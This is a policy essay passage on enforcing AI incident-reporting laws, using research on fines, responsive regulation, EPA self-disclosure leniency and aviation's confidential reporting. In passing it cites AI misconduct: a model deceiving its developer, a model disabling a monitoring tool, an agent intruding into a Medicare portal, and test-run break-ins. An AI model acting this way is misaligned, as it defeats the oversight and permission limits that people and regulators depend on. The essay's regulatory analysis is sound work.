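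*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini 2005) repeated the experiment with records for each family and with managers who had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose at the centres with a fine and did not fall after the fine ended. It rose most among families who had often been late before. But the paper is a short draft by the same two researchers who ran the original experiment. In an online survey experiment, which readers discuss in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*, people instead said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. People are bad at predicting their own behaviour, so the survey does not refute the field studies, but it does make the effect look less general than the paper's title suggests.

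Fines could have changed behaviour in both the mills and the day-care centres by changing how strict people thought enforcement was. Mill managers had seen regulators ignore most violations, so they learned from a fine that the regulator was stricter than they had believed. Parents had vaguely feared something worse than a fine, and concluded that the centre was more lenient than they had thought. If this is right, the effect of the first penalty under an AI law will depend on whether developers expected a harsher or a milder one. A $20,000 penalty for a late incident report might alarm companies that expected no enforcement, but it would reassure those that expected to pay the full million.

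New York's daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement is the AI penalty most like the day-care fine, since it is small and rises by a fixed amount. It still seems unlikely to reduce registration, because the day-care fine may have replaced a feeling of obligation to the teacher, and few people feel any such obligation about a form. A low, predictable penalty is riskier for incident reports, because some employees already feel that they ought to warn people. Their managers could begin to treat a late warning as something the company has paid for.

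### Persuasion first, sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite advise regulators to begin with persuasion and become tougher only if a company does not cooperate. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid, with most cases staying at the bottom, where officials explain the rules and ask for improvements. Warning letters come next, then civil penalties, then criminal ones, and at the top the regulator takes away the company's licence. Officials move back down when a company reforms.

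They argue that many companies are willing to comply, and that punishing those companies immediately wastes money and makes them defensive. Less willing companies cooperate with a friendly official because they expect punishment if they don't. Persuasion therefore works only if the regulator has severe sanctions and would use them.

The EU's AI Office has adopted a version of this approach. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's "first tool of choice". It announced that these dialogues would continue, and might intensify, once the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. If dialogue is not enough, the Office can use its formal powers to demand information or access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have a model withdrawn from the market. On 24 August it escalated by sending developers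 its first formal requests for information.

The leading developers published almost no training summaries until the fines were close, which suggests that friendly contact achieves little on its own. But the summaries are an imperfect test of the dialogues, which the Commission says are meant to improve how developers assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer might have greatly improved its safety testing after a meeting in Brussels and still left the summary until July. Outsiders can't check this because the dialogues are private.

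*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the state checks their claims. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but cannot fine anyone. The attorney general brings cases and needs some way of learning that a report is missing. The attorney general's investigation into the Hugging Face breach came after the companies had announced the breach themselves.

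California's maximum fine of $1 million is also rather low. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. Small fines still worked on the mills, but a mill could violate its limits every month and be fined each time. Frontier developers should have far fewer incidents to report, so the threat of repeated fines is weaker. For a company of this size, the EU's power to take a model off the market is a much more credible last resort, if developers believe the Commission would use it against a model that millions of Europeans rely on.

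Regulators have good reasons to start with dialogue. The industry is small enough for officials to know every large developer, and the definition of an incident is vague enough that honest companies will want to discuss it. But regulators risk becoming dependent on the companies for knowledge and future jobs. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are common in a field with few experts, and the state office needs people who understand the models. But these moves make it more important that someone outside these circles can see when persuasion has failed.

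### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, a facility that discovers its own violation can escape some or all of the penalty. It must disclose the violation within 21 days, correct it, usually within 60 days, and keep auditing itself. The agency excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Many of the disclosures concern paperwork, such as a missing report on toxic chemicals.

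Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether facilities behaved better after using the policy. They compared 688 of these facilities with about 19,300 that had disclosed nothing but were in the same industries and had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, than expected from the comparison group. Inspectors also visited them 17% less often.

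Most of the improvement came from facilities with clean records. Their accidental releases fell by 23%, while those of facilities with recent violations fell by a statistically insignificant 7%. Inspectors seem to have noticed the difference, because only the facilities with clean records received fewer visits. Toffel and Short (2011) again found, in the later published version, that facilities improved after reporting themselves, and concluded that regulators were right to inspect them less.

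The study's main weakness is that facilities chose whether to disclose. A new manager who cares about safety might both confess to an old violation and repair the tanks, in which case leniency caused neither. Other results are less favourable. Among 178 chemical plants, those that used the Audit Policy had about the same emissions afterwards as those that did not. Toffel and Short also cite a review of voluntary environmental programmes, which found that participants did no better than other companies.

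Even so, the fall in inspections is relevant to AI developers, who may fear that reporting an incident will attract more scrutiny than keeping quiet. An EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a facility with one mistake was probably making others, but on average inspectors visited self-reporters less often. An AI regulator could go further and promise fewer inspections in advance. Extending that promise to every developer would be unwise, since the facilities with poor records did not earn the same trust.

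It is also uncertain how leniency would work with so few companies. Kaplow and Shavell's case for it assumes many small firms. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) models industries with fewer firms and finds that leniency for self-reporters can raise or lower compliance, depending on the level of competition. Leniency would still save regulators money on detection, but it might not improve compliance.

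### How aviation separates reports from punishment

American aviation offers a different kind of leniency, mainly to individuals. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace, or a mechanic who notices a fault in the maintenance records, can report it to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes violations. The system dates from 1975, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved before it shares what it has learned. It time-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name, sends it back to the reporter, and keeps no copy.

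That slip of paper becomes useful if the FAA hears about the violation from somebody else. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
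- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the day when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who reports therefore gives up very little and gains some protection. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except those about crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards with names attached. Pilots must still file any mandatory reports.

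The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. How much safer the scheme has made flying is less clear. Toffel and Short note that in 2004, nearly thirty years after the scheme began, the US government's audit office found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring its effectiveness.

Aviation's leniency does not cover accidents, so a similar scheme for AI would suit near misses better than the most serious incidents. It could cover a model that deceived its developer without hurting anyone, or a theft of model weights that falls outside the state acts.

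Anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Removing the airline's name from a report about a confusing runway sign hides the pilot among thousands of others, but an engineer who reports that a frontier model disabled a particular monitoring tool would probably identify the company to anyone in the industry, and perhaps the team. California already has half of the aviation arrangement, because the office that receives incident reports is separate from the attorney general. However, keeping the reports from the public doesn't guarantee that prosecutors will never use them.

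### Finding incidents that companies do not report

Leniency gives companies little reason to report if they expect nobody to find out. Employees are among those who might alert regulators. When EU enforcement started, the AI Office had secure online channels for people who work with AI providers and for companies that build products on somebody else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can also complain about the AI systems that the Office supervises. Companies that build on a model may notice strange behaviour in their own products, but they do not see what happens in the developer's internal tests.

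Employees do see the tests, and California gives some protection to those who blow the whistle. But someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. OpenAI took about two months to find its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, and until then probably nobody could have come forward. An engineer may also decide not to risk a job over a confusing log, particularly if colleagues disagree about what it means.

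Auditors could look for incidents that employees have missed. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Random checks of the logs would not find much, though. Anthropic had to review 141,006 test runs to find its three break-ins. If each break-in occurred in a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them, and reading 10,000 would have raised the chance to about 20%. An auditor would do better to test whether the company's search tools can find an incident planted in the logs, or to check whether staff followed up the alerts those tools raised.

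Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. A company that breaks a voluntary promise does not face a statutory fine for that.

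Outside evaluators who work within the companies can see more. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from the research nonprofit METR would have access much like employees' access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

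Such evaluators may well hear about an incident that an annual auditor would miss. Their presence could also discourage managers from hiding one, because several more people would have to stay silent. However, they assess risks and do not inspect for the state. An evaluator studying a model's ability to do research may have no reason to open the security logs, and the agreed scope of the work could exclude them.

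Redactions can also be more extensive than readers might expect. In a November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR wrote that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help others accelerate their work, which may be a good reason. But if a company could redact the details of an incident in the same way, evaluators would know those details and its customers would not. This matters more where the law caps the fine at $1 million, because a large developer then has much more to fear from its customers than from the state.
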